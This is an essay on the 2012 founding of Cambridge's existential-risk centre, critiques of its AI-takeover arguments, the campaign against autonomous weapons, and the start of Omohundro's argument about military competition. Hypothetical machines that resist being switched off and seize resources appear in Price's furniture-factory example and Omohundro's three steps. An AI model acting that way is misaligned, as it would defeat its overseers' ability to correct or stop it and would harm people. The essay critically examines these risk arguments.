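In 2012, a philosopher, an astronomer and a software engineer proposed the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge. That same year, Chalmers asked for a hundred people to think hard about a singularity, and the centre would employ a few people to do so. The founders' arguments about AI came mostly from Good and Vinge. Their main contribution was Cambridge's reputation, which they deliberately used.

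### How the founders met

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer, helped found Skype and sold his shares after eBay bought it. According to Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?*, in 2007 he came across an essay in which Yudkowsky predicted that superintelligence would end human civilisation within thirty years. Tallinn wrote a program to collect Yudkowsky's writings, more than a thousand articles and blog posts, and spent most of a year reading them. He then talked to Yudkowsky for four hours in a Californian café and gave $5,000 to the Singularity Institute. The centre's interest in AI therefore came directly from the Singularity Institute, which many academics had found hard to take seriously.

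In August 2011 Tallinn spoke at a conference in Copenhagen and shared a taxi to the conference dinner with Huw Price, an Australian philosopher who was about to take up a chair at Cambridge. Price recalled in *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen* (2013), an essay for the New York Times, that Tallinn thought an AI accident was as likely to kill him as cancer or heart disease. Cancer alone kills roughly a quarter of people in rich countries, so this was a very high estimate. Price has never seen a strong case for it, and Tallinn told him that he wasn't always so pessimistic. But Price was impressed that somebody from the software business believed it and was spending his time on the risk.

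Price already knew Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal and a former president of the Royal Society, who had written a book about catastrophic risk in 2003. Rees worried mainly about biotechnology, and about people releasing something deadly "by error or by terror". To bring Rees and Tallinn together, Price got Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy to invite Tallinn to lecture on 1 February 2012. Price recalled in *Calling Attention to Elephants* (2024) that some of the staff there feared the topic was too "way out" for their lecture series. According to Hebden's *Playing with Technological Dominoes* (2015), Price, Rees and Tallinn agreed to found the existential risk centre when they met during that visit.

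The centre's website went up in June 2012, and the university announced the project on 25 November. Tallinn contributed nearly $200,000. The list of topics soon grew under Rees's influence to include synthetic biology, runaway climate change and geoengineering. Tallinn remained mainly interested in AI, and he later called the other risks "gateway drugs" that would lead people to take it seriously.

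The founders used "existential risk" more narrowly than Bostrom had, to mean roughly a catastrophic risk to our species that arises from human technology. This left out asteroids and volcanoes, which they regarded as better studied and probably less dangerous.

Early on, Price told Rees that some of these issues had a reputation for being "a bit flakey". Rees agreed, and said the project was important because serious risks might be going unexamined just because of that reputation. They therefore filled the advisory board with highly respected people, whose names could help the risks get a hearing. The University of Auckland's *Sir Martin Rees on the Global Village Idiots* (2014) lists the physicists Stephen Hawking and Max Tegmark among them.

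### Price's argument

Price's essay appeared on 27 January 2013. Its argument rests on three propositions:

1. The level and general shape of human intelligence are products of biological constraints and accidents.
2. That intelligence is nevertheless essential to us, because it more or less makes us who we are and accounts for our success.
3. Technology is likely to let us bypass the constraints, either by altering our own minds or by building machines with comparable abilities.

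A human brain has to fit through a birth canal and run on an ordinary diet, and evolution could only make it by modifying existing animals. An engineer would face none of these limits. Price compared our intelligence to Mount Fuji, a peak of a particular height and shape on which people have lived for hundreds of generations. Its height above the surrounding country represents the advantage that lets us dominate other species. If technology could reshape the mountain or build higher ones, it would change something that has stayed fixed throughout human history. Price saw "no compelling grounds for confidence" that we would come through this in reasonable shape.

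His second proposition is weaker than it looks. Price wrote that our biological endowment has hardly changed for many thousands of years, and also that we have recently become much better at controlling our surroundings. Most of that improvement must therefore have come from accumulated knowledge, tools and organisation, and Price did allow in passing that culture may play a role. A machine with a better brain than ours would not automatically have our power, any more than a brilliant person alone on an island would. It might pick up the knowledge quickly by reading, but it would still need equipment, or people willing to do what it asked.

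Some critics complain that nobody has clearly defined intelligence. Price responded by asking what intelligence does. Humans stand out because they control their environment far better than any other species, so he asked whether a machine could control it better still, a question that doesn't need to mention intelligence. Chalmers had similarly measured intelligence by behaviour, but Price's version is more relevant because people fear losing that control. It also answers those who say that a computer will never write philosophy or appreciate the sublime. Even if they are right, a machine without these abilities might run the planet more effectively than we do.

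Price's example was an automated factory with the simple goal of making furniture. It calculates that it could make vastly more by taking over resources that people need to survive. Price wrote that nobody expects a furniture factory to do philosophy, and asked whether that made it any less dangerous. Steve Omohundro had argued more generally that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to acquire resources.

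People who worry about machines like the furniture factory in Price's example call them "dumb optimizers", but only the goal is dumb. To seize a country's timber and electricity, the factory would have to understand markets and engineering, foresee that people would resist, and defeat them. This may take much the same abilities as philosophy, such as reasoning about unfamiliar situations and about what others believe. The example is a good reason not to assume that a very capable machine is safe just because its goal sounds harmless, but it gives no reason to think that a machine good only at making furniture could take over the world.

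The word "control" similarly covers very different abilities. Price defended it by pointing out that machines already control cars, but keeping a car on the road requires far less control than preventing seven billion people from switching a machine off.

### Possible and likely

Price had two replies to people who doubt that machines will ever get so far. He called the first "the blow to the head". Like Chalmers, he took the brain as proof that intelligence can be built, so anyone who understood how it works could in principle copy it. He conceded that biology might already have reached a fundamental maximum, or that understanding the brain might be beyond us for the foreseeable future.

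The second reply, "the blow from below", is a challenge to say how far up the mountain a machine could climb, whether as far as a fish or an early mammal. Anyone who sets a limit must say what biology did next that no machine could do, and Price had no idea what a plausible answer would be.

This argument works well against anyone who thinks human-level AI is impossible. It is much weaker against someone who thinks it is very far off, because a climb can be possible at every step and still take too long. Suppose, using invented figures, that there are seven steps from fish to human, that the first takes engineers a year, and that each later step takes ten times as long as the one before. Every step is possible, and nobody can name the point where machines must stop, but the seventh step takes a million years.

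Price and Tallinn had tried to address timing in *Artificial intelligence*, an article published in The Conversation on 5 August 2012. They treated human intelligence as a horizontal line, since it has to fit inside a skull, and computing as a rising curve. The power of chips was doubling every two years, and computers had overtaken people at chess and trivia games. They wrote that "a steeply rising curve and a horizontal line seem destined to intersect".

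The lines need not meet, as McDermott showed with his series of shrinking gains. To draw both on one graph, someone would first have to work out how much computing, and what software, it takes to do a brain's work. The two men admitted that they did not know how big the gap was. Their best evidence was a study by Bostrom and his Oxford colleague Anders Sandberg, which suggested that brain emulation might be good enough by about the middle of this century.

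Hui (2012), in the Associated Press report *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans*, quotes Price as calling it "a reasonable prediction" that intelligence would escape the constraints of biology in this century or the next. By the end of his essay, Price claimed only that he saw no good reason to believe this would never happen, or would take longer than we could reasonably care about. To support the prediction, he would have needed evidence of how fast machines were gaining the broad abilities that control requires, rather than skill at individual games.

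He would also have needed evidence that the machines would do harm. In their article, Price and Tallinn expected machines to be indifferent to humans, as Yudkowsky and Chalmers had. They argued that love, happiness, survival and even hostility matter to us because of our evolutionary history, which computer programs don't share. Gorillas are dying out mainly because humans control the environment in ways that hurt them, though few of the people responsible have anything against gorillas. The comparison makes the danger easy to picture, but gorillas did not design us. People will at least try to choose their machines' goals, and we can't infer from the gorillas how often they will fail.

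Price thought it sensible to act without settling any of this. He borrowed Tallinn's comparison to wearing a seat belt, which makes sense even though accidents are rare and belts occasionally make things worse. In 2024 he stated the principle more exactly, crediting the philosopher Heather Douglas with the idea that the greater the harm, the more improbable a risk has to be before we can responsibly ignore it.

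*Terminator studies and the silliness heuristic*, a University of Oxford blog post written in response to the centre's press coverage, considers how improbable a risk must be before we can dismiss it. If experts disagreed about whether an asteroid would hit us, most people would pay astronomers to find out, but nobody would pay for research on the danger of summoning demons. Many people put AI in the same class as demons. The post argues that they are too hasty, because experts do disagree about AI, and because our sense of what is silly comes from past experience and is unreliable about unprecedented technology.

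A comment below the post suggests that we could perhaps ignore any risk smaller than one in seven billion a year, because even a disaster that killed everybody would, at those odds, kill one person a year on average. But hardly anyone could be sure that a risk is that small. If three independent arguments against a risk each have a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, the chance that all three are wrong is one in a billion, which is still above that threshold.

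This argument gives a strong reason to look into AI but only a weak reason to expect to find anything. Price has used the same principle to argue for a second look at cold fusion, based on two chemists' claim in 1989 that they had produced nuclear heat in a simple electrolysis experiment. Google paid for a new investigation, and by Price's account the results were mainly negative, though he could fairly reply that the claim was still worth checking.

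At a seminar the centre held in March 2015, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch criticised experiments that had made bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. Hebden reports that Lipsitch combined the small chance of an accidental release with the death toll of the pandemic that might follow, which could exceed a billion, and concluded that each year of such work in one laboratory was equivalent to causing at least 2,000 deaths. Derek Smith, who had helped to carry out one of the studies, answered that the world needed to know which mutations to prepare for. Nobody could make a comparable estimate for AI. According to the centre's executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, some leading developers expected human-level AI within 30 to 40 years, while others thought it would take as long as 300.

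### What people made of it

The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder heard Tallinn's talk in Copenhagen and wrote about it the next day in *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?* (2011). She thought the hard part would be building a machine that ran as stably as a human body for long enough to learn how the world works, and she expected people to enhance their own intelligence instead. She also doubted that an intelligent species would wipe us out, because it would understand that life takes time and resources to create. She argued that people destroy life through negligence or stupidity, so the best protection was to make the machines really intelligent.

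One of Hossenfelder's readers replied with the example of a program that aims only to make paperclips and becomes intelligent enough to turn the whole Earth into paperclip factories. Hossenfelder answered that such a machine would see the practical benefits of diversity. Those benefits might lead it to keep some variety in its factories, but they give it no reason to preserve humans.

Her last objection is harder to answer. She didn't see why she should mind human extinction if something more intelligent took over, as long as nobody suffered and the machines preserved parts of human culture. Bostrom's definition is compatible with this view, but the Cambridge founders defined existential risk in terms of our species, so any such replacement is a catastrophe under their definition.

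Tallinn's lecture at Cambridge got a similar reception. *The Intelligence Stairway* (Loveless, 2012) summarised his argument that the Earth's future passes from one controlling agent to the next, each created by the one before. Evolution produced humans, and humans may now produce machines that take over from them, which he argued would make an ecological catastrophe almost inevitable. Tallinn thought general AI would most likely emerge by accident, from a bug in a program. This was the least convincing part of his case, since bugs normally make programs worse.

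The technology writer John Naughton attended, and in *Are we really “evolution’s biggest mistake”?* he described the audience as "intrigued but unconvinced". One listener scoffed at the use of Apple's Siri as evidence of how well computers understood people. Another doubted that computers would ever understand context, an objection that now looks weak. Naughton's colleague Anil Madhavapeddy argued that an advanced AI would find better resources elsewhere in space than on Earth and would be in no hurry. He was more afraid of ordinary insecure computers. He thought a successor to Stuxnet, the worm that had damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, might cause a disaster by mistake, and he called general AI "an unfortunate distraction" from making computers secure.

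Price's essay describes another doubter, a Cambridge zoologist who worried most about designer bacteria and found the AI risk far-fetched by comparison. The zoologist admitted that he was no expert, but added that in many areas even experts do little better than chance. If he was right, that weakens both his own dismissal of the AI risk and the experts' forecasts.

On LessWrong, a forum Yudkowsky had founded, the post *NYT Article about Existential Risk from AI* found nothing new in Price's essay but welcomed the mainstream attention.

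Newspapers had covered the centre two months earlier. Price told reporters that the danger lay in "machines that are not malicious, but machines whose interests don't include us". The BBC quoted him under the headline *Risk of robot uprising wiping out human race to be studied*, with a picture of the Terminator. Hui mentioned HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and Legge (2012) mentioned the film *I, Robot* in *Will machines kill mankind?*. In India, the Millennium Post also joked about the Terminator in its headline, *Cambridge University set to open centre for ‘terminator studies’* (2012).

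The Terminator was a poor illustration because it hunts people on purpose, whereas Price had in mind machines that don't care about us. It is also a weapon, and in the films the US military developed the computer system behind it. The picture thus merged the fear of superintelligence with the fear of autonomous weapons, and so did the text of some reports. HumanIPO's *Cambridge researchers to assess risk of killer robots to humans* presented the centre as the latest move against "killer robots". In Seradata's *Cambridge apocalypse scenarios include H-bombs, asteroids and Terminator robots* (2012), a commentator added AI that controls war machines to the list of threats and mentioned drones. The timing probably added to the confusion, since the US Defense Department had issued its directive on autonomous weapons only four days before the university's announcement.

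The founders had not made these claims about autonomous weapons or competition. Autonomous weapons play no part in the argument of Price's essay. They are also absent from Loveless's account of the lecture and from Price's article with Tallinn, where the only robots that deal with bombs are ones that investigate suspicious packages. The University of Cambridge announcement names biotechnology, nanotechnology, extreme climate change and AI. Price blamed collective short-sightedness, not competition, and compared humanity to a badly organised committee driving a fast vehicle through unfamiliar country. Armed robots did come up in the comments on Hossenfelder's post, where one reader worried less about robots as smart as humans than about robots that were only as smart as ants but had powerful weapons.

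### The centre after 2012

The centre attracted publicity sooner than funding. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who joined in November 2012, told Hebden that people wrongly assumed the university would pay for a centre with famous founders. In April 2015 CSER was still a network without premises, and its first postdoctoral researchers started that September. By then it had helped to organise a conference in Puerto Rico that led to an open letter on AI research. According to CSER's *About us*, it launched the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in 2016, with £10 million for ten years.

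In 2015 Price said that AI risk had become a much more mainstream topic in two years, "partly thanks to CSER". In 2024 he wrote more cautiously that the causes were hard to disentangle and that the Cambridge work "may have played some part". The later claim is easier to defend, because Bostrom's book and a public warning from Hawking had both appeared in 2014.

The centre has been part of Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity since 2023. That year the historian Matthew Connelly became its director, in a five-year post made possible by a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with similar risks. S. M. Amadae, a political scientist who studies nuclear war, climate change and AI, became director in March 2025, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's page *Sonja Amadae*. The centre now teaches a master's degree in Global Risk and Resilience.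 In April 2026 it advertised for a researcher to work on a publicly funded programme that gives civil servants better access to academic research.

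## The 2012 call to ban fully autonomous weapons

On 19 November 2012, six days before Cambridge announced its centre on existential risk, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published *Losing Humanity*, a 50-page report calling for a treaty against fully autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch described it as the first major publication on the subject by a non-governmental organisation. The roboticist Noel Sharkey, the philosophers Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow and the physicist Jürgen Altmann had already founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) in 2009 to press for limits on military robots.

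Human Rights Watch wrote that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist, but that many experts expected them within 20 to 30 years (roughly 2032 to 2042), and some expected them sooner. The date depends on the definition. By the Pentagon's broader definition, which includes supervised weapons, navies had owned autonomous weapons for decades. Human Rights Watch treated those as precursors and was mainly worried about machines that would work among people and choose which of them to shoot.

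Steve Goose, who directed the group's arms division, wanted an early ban because governments would be harder to persuade once they had invested in the weapons. States had set a precedent in 1995 by agreeing to ban lasers designed to blind people, before armies had brought them into general use. But unlike a blinding laser, which is a distinct device that armies can do without, autonomy is a feature that engineers can add to almost any weapon.

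### What the machines did and what people decided

Human Rights Watch reasoned from weapons and prototypes that already did part of the job.

| System | What the machine did | What a person still decided |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx, an American ship's gun, and C-RAM, its land version | Tracked incoming missiles, rockets or shells by radar and fired at them | When to allow automatic fire, and what to treat as a target |
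| SGR-1, a South Korean sentry gun | Detected people in the demilitarised zone bordering North Korea and aimed at them | Whether to fire |
| X-47B, a US Navy prototype aircraft | Took off from an aircraft carrier and landed on it | What mission to fly (it carried no weapons) |
| Taranis, a British prototype combat aircraft | Searched for enemies, identified them and located them | Whether to attack |

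A person makes the important judgement about the ship's gun in advance. The philosopher Vincent Müller's *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News* (2016) explains that the commander lets a Phalanx fire freely only when anything fast and shaped like a missile is almost certainly hostile. The UK Ministry of Defence's *The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2011) accepted automatic fire from Phalanx and C-RAM in Afghanistan because no human could respond in time.

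The other machines were closer to what Human Rights Watch feared, but people still decided whether to shoot. The sentry gun reportedly also had an automatic mode, so whether it needed a human order may have depended on its settings. Müller quotes a UN report stating that Taranis could also defend itself against enemy aircraft, so it is unclear whether a person would have to approve those shots.

These machines were far from being able to tell fighters from farmers. Their task was easier, because an incoming missile doesn't look like a civilian and almost nobody has an innocent reason to walk through the Korean demilitarised zone. Military plans were better evidence of where the technology was heading. Human Rights Watch quoted a roadmap in which the Pentagon foresaw "gradually reducing the degree of human control" over unmanned systems, and a document in which the US Army named full autonomy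 as the ultimate goal. These plans didn't prove that the machines would work, but part of the worry was that armies would use them whether or not they worked well.

Two accidents in 2003 had already shown that a human veto can fail to stop a weapon system from attacking the wrong target. During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries, which shoot down aircraft and missiles, destroyed two friendly planes. On 23 March a Patriot system classified a returning British Tornado as a missile homing in on its radar. The Tornado's identification signal wasn't working, and the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They fired and killed both airmen. On 2 April another Patriot killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later noted that the system was largely automatic and that its operators had learned to trust the software.

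These deaths support the group's view that supervision can be too limited to matter. They support the proposed ban less strongly, because it was aimed at future weapons and might not have covered the Patriot.

### The case for a ban

The law of war requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians, which is difficult when the fighters don't wear uniforms. Human Rights Watch imagined a frightened mother running after her two children and shouting at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. The soldier could recognise her fear and see that the children were playing, but a robot might register only one person running towards it and two others with weapons. Better cameras might identify the toys, but the robot would still need to understand why the mother was running. The example was a fair account of robots in 2012 but a poorer basis for a permanent ban, because later machines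 might interpret such a scene correctly.

The law also prohibits attacks that would harm civilians excessively in relation to the military advantage, a rule known as proportionality. Suppose a missile fired at a house would probably kill three civilians. A commander might lawfully accept this if the house contained the general directing an offensive, but not if it contained an army cook. A computer can estimate the deaths, but there is no agreed number of civilian lives that a general is worth, and his military value changes during the battle. Human Rights Watch concluded that the rule requires human judgement. Programmers couldn't write these judgements in advance, because nobody can foresee every situation.

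Even where the law permits killing, soldiers sometimes hold back out of compassion. Human Rights Watch was especially concerned that dictators, whose troops may refuse to fire on their own people, could use robots that would not refuse. *Shaking the Foundations*, which the group published in May 2014, extended the argument to policing. A police officer can often talk an armed man into giving up, and can learn something from his tone of voice. A robot would be bad at both, and a person who had never faced one might behave strangely and look like a threat.

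The last argument was about accountability. Punishing a robot would be pointless, since it can't suffer. A commander is liable for crimes by subordinates if he knew or should have known about them and did nothing, but he might have no way to foresee what an autonomous weapon would do. The manufacturer might escape liability too, since American courts generally give defence contractors immunity for the design of weapons. Human Rights Watch thought that unless somebody had built or deployed the robot intending a crime, probably nobody would be held responsible for the deaths it caused, and victims would get neither justice nor compensation.

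Human Rights Watch added that sending machines instead of soldiers would make it easier to go to war. The British ministry had made the same point more bluntly in its 2011 note. Drones alone had carried out the recent strikes in Pakistan and Yemen, it observed, although capable manned aircraft were available, and it thought it unlikely that anyone would have used as much force without drones. This is an argument against drones of every kind, including those flown remotely. Because remote pilots are already safe, letting the aircraft choose its own targets would make it only slightly easier politically to go to war.

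### The British and American positions

The UK Ministry of Defence issued its note on 30 March 2011 to stimulate debate, and warned that the note did not represent a consensus. According to *New MoD document on use of drones, same old spin*, by the campaign site Drone Wars, press coverage so alarmed officials that they removed the note from the ministry's website for six months.

The note defines an autonomous system very narrowly, as one that understands the intention behind an order and grasps a situation as well as a human does, so that it is "in effect" self-aware. A machine that follows programmed rules is only automated, however complicated the rules are. By this definition, a drone that searched a town and shot people according to a very long list of rules would not be autonomous. British politicians later described their position of not wanting autonomous weapons as "absolutely clear",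 but a promise about such weapons covers very little under this definition. More usefully, the ministry also stated in the note that it had no current intention of developing systems that worked without human intervention in the chain of command over weapons.

The ministry wrote that it would be only a small technical step from a drone that reports targets to one that fires on them by itself, and that this would be "entirely legal" if the machine properly assessed the principles of the law of war. The British campaign group Article 36 called this view of the law naive in *Killer Robots*. The ministry itself expected proportionality and distinction to be particularly difficult for a machine to assess. It thought they would probably require artificial intelligence, by which it meant something beyond clever automation. The consensus forecast, it wrote, was that this was 5 to 15 years away, though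 some estimates were far later. Until then, it expected people to remain involved whenever a drone used weapons, except in niche tasks.

The ministry held that the last person to authorise an action remains responsible for it. But it admitted that this assumes a predictable machine, and that machines become less predictable as missions get longer and more complex. It therefore thought that someone would have to supervise the whole mission over a two-way data link. With that requirement, a weapon that can operate without contact loses most of its advantage.

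The US Department of Defense issued *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), also known as Directive 3000.09, two days after *Losing Humanity* came out. The directive was very unlikely to be a reply, because fifteen pages of Pentagon policy would take longer than two days to write. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) describes it as the first policy any country had announced on fully autonomous weapons. The directive requires both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate".

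This requirement does not mean keeping a human in the loop. A commander who orders an autonomous submarine to attack any warship in a certain stretch of ocean has exercised judgement over the use of force, even though no one approves each target.

The directive lets three groups of weapons go through ordinary procurement:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected, and which must not choose new ones if they lose contact;
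- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, provided that they don't select humans as targets;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal and non-physical force, such as jamming, against equipment.

Anything else needs the approval of two under secretaries of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, both before formal development and before the military fields it. These officials must check its testing, safeguards and legality. If there is an urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive all of these conditions except the legal review. The policy does not cover mines or cyber weapons.

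Opponents of the weapons disagreed about how to interpret the directive. Human Rights Watch (2013) called it in effect the world's first moratorium on lethal fully autonomous weapons, but said it might be hard to sustain if other countries began to deploy them. Gubrud (2012), writing for ICRAC in *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, called it "at first glance a stony rejection" of a ban, because it presumed that the United States would develop and use such weapons. Gubrud's reading fits the text better. The directive prohibits no type of weapon outright, and would permit a robot that hunts people if three officials approved it twice. It may still have slowed development, since few project managers want to ask for those approvals.

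The Pentagon replaced the directive in January 2023 and kept the sentence about human judgement. Human Rights Watch (2023) said the Pentagon had missed an opportunity to clear up the ambiguities.

### The case against a ban

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued that robots might one day obey the law of war better than people do. He cited a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006. Fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that they should treat civilians with dignity and respect, and about one in ten admitted to mistreating them. A robot feels no anger or fear and has no need to protect itself, so it can wait until somebody shoots at it before firing back. Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", software that would block any attack the rules did not allow. The British ministry also observed that a robot could not commit an atrocity out of rage,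 as American troops had at My Lai in Vietnam in 1968.

Such a governor can only be as accurate as the information it receives. It might reliably block attacks on people its sensors identify as civilians and still allow an attack on the mother with her children, because the sensors had labelled them fighters. Sharkey argued that nobody could write the definition of a civilian that a computer would need, since the main treaty describes a civilian only as a person who is not a combatant. He also doubted that robots would have the common sense to apply such a definition.

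Arkin compared future robots with frightened soldiers, while Sharkey compared the robots of his day with soldiers at their best. Neither comparison does much to show whether letting robots select their own targets would protect civilians. A remotely controlled robot can also wait for the enemy to shoot first, because its operator is in no danger. The useful test would be whether a robot that selects its own targets harms fewer civilians than the same robot controlled by a calm operator with time to think, but nobody had data on this. Arkin supported a moratorium until robots could meet the legal standards, but not a ban.

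Michael Schmitt, a law professor at the US Naval War College, thought that Human Rights Watch had confused unlawful weapons with unlawful uses of weapons. A rifle is lawful although people can murder civilians with it. By the same reasoning, an autonomous weapon is unlawful in itself only if nobody could use it lawfully, and some places have no civilians, such as the open sea or an empty desert. Müller gives the example of a drone ordered to attack ships in waters where the commander has good reason to expect only the enemy's navy.

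Schmitt was right about existing law, and his point refutes Human Rights Watch's blanket claim that these weapons could not meet that law's requirements. But the group was asking for a new law. States have sometimes banned weapons with lawful uses because they expected armies to use them unlawfully too. In a desperate war, an army with thousands of autonomous drones might not keep them over empty ocean.

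In a 2013 paper, the law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman argued that a ban would not work because autonomy arrives in small steps, each easy to defend and none obviously crossing a line. They also argued that a ban might deprive armies of weapons that would kill fewer civilians. They wanted states to develop standards gradually as the technology changed. Laws can set limits without a sharp natural boundary, as speed limits do, but checking compliance is a bigger problem. From the outside, a sentry gun that waits for an order looks the same as one that doesn't, and an army could turn one into the other by changing its software.

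Müller went furthest and concluded that killer robots were probably good news. His most original argument, about responsibility, compared them to a bridge over a river that is usually two metres deep and has never risen above five in two centuries. A flood reaches eight metres and the bridge collapses, killing people. If everyone took due care, the deaths are an accident and nobody is to blame, and we still build bridges. Müller wanted to hold weapons to a similar standard. Making or supplying robots that fell short of it would be a war crime, a soldier who misused a robot would be responsible, and the rare remaining deaths would be accidents. He added that robots could record everything they did, which would make human crimes easier to prove.

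The bridge analogy works against the demand that somebody must be to blame for every wrongful death, but it works less well for war in general. Unlike a flood that destroys a bridge, an enemy will deliberately look for ways to fool a weapon, so failures outside the tested conditions could be common. Müller accepted that frequent gaps in responsibility would rule a weapon out, so he and Human Rights Watch disagreed partly about how often the machines would fail, which was unknown. Recordings would help only if armies released them, and an army that wanted to hide a crime would control the evidence.

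Müller also granted that the robots could make wars more likely in the short run, but thought the danger would fall once the other side had them too. He gave little evidence for this, and rivals with equal weapons have often fought. His conclusion also depends on who has the robots. He described a bird-sized drone that could follow a person's phone signal and kill him, and conceded that the consequences would be bad if such drones became cheap and easy to obtain. He wanted to prevent their spread without banning them, which would be difficult because phones and toys use much of the same technology.

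Asaro argued that people have a duty not to hand over the decision to kill to machines, however well the machines perform. His reasons were that the law requires someone to weigh the particular case, and that a computation is not a judgement even when it gives the right answer. *Losing Humanity* also appealed to the Martens clause, an old provision of the law of war that invokes "the principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience" where no treaty applies.

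Asaro's argument gives a reason for a permanent ban, which arguments about poor sensors cannot do, since sensors could improve. It also implies that an army should send soldiers even if they would wrongly kill a hundred civilians where robots would kill fifty. Some people will accept that because they think each victim is owed a human decision. Others will think that saving fifty more lives matters more. This disagreement is about ethics, so further work on robots would not resolve it.

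### The campaign and the United Nations

In April 2013 a coalition of organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, with Human Rights Watch as coordinator. It demanded a ban on developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons.

Christof Heyns, a South African law professor who was then a UN special rapporteur, defined fully autonomous weapons in almost the same way as the Pentagon in his *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (Heyns, 2013). He called on each country to stop producing, acquiring and using them for the time being, but did not ask for an immediate ban. He also proposed an independent panel to study the question. According to Article 36's *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'*, the report led to the first discussion of the subject by states in an international forum, at the Human Rights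 Council on 30 May 2013.

Heyns told the Council that "war without reflection is mechanical slaughter" (UN News, *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots*). He also argued that machines "lack morality and mortality" and should not have power over human life and death (JURIST, *UN rights expert calls for ban on lethal autonomous robotics*, 2013). This is close to Asaro's view, but Heyns was more cautious about the law. Müller quotes him accepting that robots might foreseeably comply with it in certain circumstances, especially alongside human soldiers.

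The discussion then moved to the Convention on Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which states had banned blinding lasers. In November 2013 its 117 member states agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts. The European Parliament called for a ban in February 2014. The experts met in Geneva from 13 to 16 May 2014 and discussed technology, ethics, law and military use. Arkin and Sharkey argued their opposing cases there. Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, Pakistan and the Holy See called for a ban, but none of them was a leading developer of military robots. The meeting had no power to adopt a treaty, and later talks continued under the same convention.

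Some delegations talked about "meaningful human control", a phrase that Article 36 had promoted. This was a stricter standard than "appropriate levels of human judgment", since the appropriate level could in principle be very low. But it was nearly as vague, and states could support it without agreeing about any particular weapon.

### Extinction and superintelligence in the debate

Human Rights Watch's objections to autonomous weapons were about civilians, dignity and justice. It did not argue that the weapons could end humanity, and did not discuss superintelligence as a danger. Heyns mentioned neither idea in his definition or his warnings to the Council. Müller opened his paper by asking whether killer robots would be "a threat to humanity", but the arguments he then answered concerned war crimes, responsibility and the frequency of wars. He and Bostrom had surveyed AI experts about human-level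 AI, but he cited the survey only to show how fast the technology was coming.

The Pentagon directive refers to "loss of control", but mainly in the sense of control passing to "unauthorized parties", such as hackers. It also requires tests for unexpected behaviour in complex surroundings. Those tests are meant to keep weapons from hitting the wrong target, not to guard against machines that form their own plans.

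The British ministry came closest to the extinction claim. It ended its chapter on ethics by asking whether people were already on an involuntary journey "towards a Terminator-like reality". In the Terminator films, machines try to exterminate humanity, but the ministry did not explain how anything like that might happen. The question follows a discussion of who would be guilty if a programming error led to a war crime. It reads as a flourish and cannot count as an official forecast of human extinction.

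The campaigners and the people who worried about superintelligence feared nearly opposite failures. Human Rights Watch thought robots would kill civilians because they understood too little. The British ministry expected better AI to help solve the legal problem, and it thought of an autonomous system as a machine with human-level understanding. To Yudkowsky or Chalmers, a machine that understood people that well would be more dangerous, because it would be better at outwitting them.

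In 2014 Human Rights Watch warned that without a ban there could be an international robotic arms race, and that armies might deploy the weapons before their artificial intelligence was good enough. It expected this competitive pressure to produce bad weapons that killed the wrong people. Yudkowsky and colleagues, who had described the same pressure in 2010, expected it to produce a machine that nobody could stop.

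## Steve Omohundro's argument from military competition

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who ran a California think tank called Self-Aware Systems, expected an arms race to produce machines that pursued their goals too well, whereas Human Rights Watch expected it to fill battlefields with robots that understood too little. He presented his argument in an Oxford keynote in December 2012, within weeks of *Losing Humanity* and the Cambridge announcement, and posted it two months later as a preprint, *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good* (2013). A journal published it in 2014 in a special volume edited by Vincent Müller, a philosopher who later argued that killer robots were probably good news.

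The paper starts from weapons and ends with machines that resist being switched off, so it connects the two worries more closely than anything discussed so far. It has three steps:

1. Military and economic rivals need decisions faster than people can make them, so they will take people out of the loop.
2. Designers will make these systems choose whatever action best serves a stated goal.
3. Almost any such goal gives a machine instrumental goals, such as staying switched on and gaining resources, and a machine that pursues these can harm people.

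### Speed, and machines that weigh costs

A machine that waits for a person's approval can't react faster than that person. Omohundro gave the examples of missile defence, cyber warfare and high-frequency trading, where milliseconds matter. Software is also cheap to copy, so a business that runs without staff can expand much more cheaply than one that has to hire people.

He based the military part of his argument on two American planning documents, which he quoted in the slides for a 2014 talk. In 2010 the Air Force predicted an advantage over "adversaries who are limited to human planning and decision speeds". In a 2011 report, the Defense Department named "supervised autonomy" as its current goal for unmanned ground vehicles and full autonomy as its ultimate goal. Omohundro described this as a goal for weapons, but unmanned ground vehicles also include robots that clear bombs or carry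 supplies. The documents are good evidence that the US military wanted faster machines with less supervision, but they provide no evidence that it wanted machines with open-ended goals, which the third step requires.

Omohundro expected very powerful autonomous systems within a decade or so. This forecast was roughly right for software, since by 2026 companies were selling AI agents that could carry out long programming tasks by themselves.

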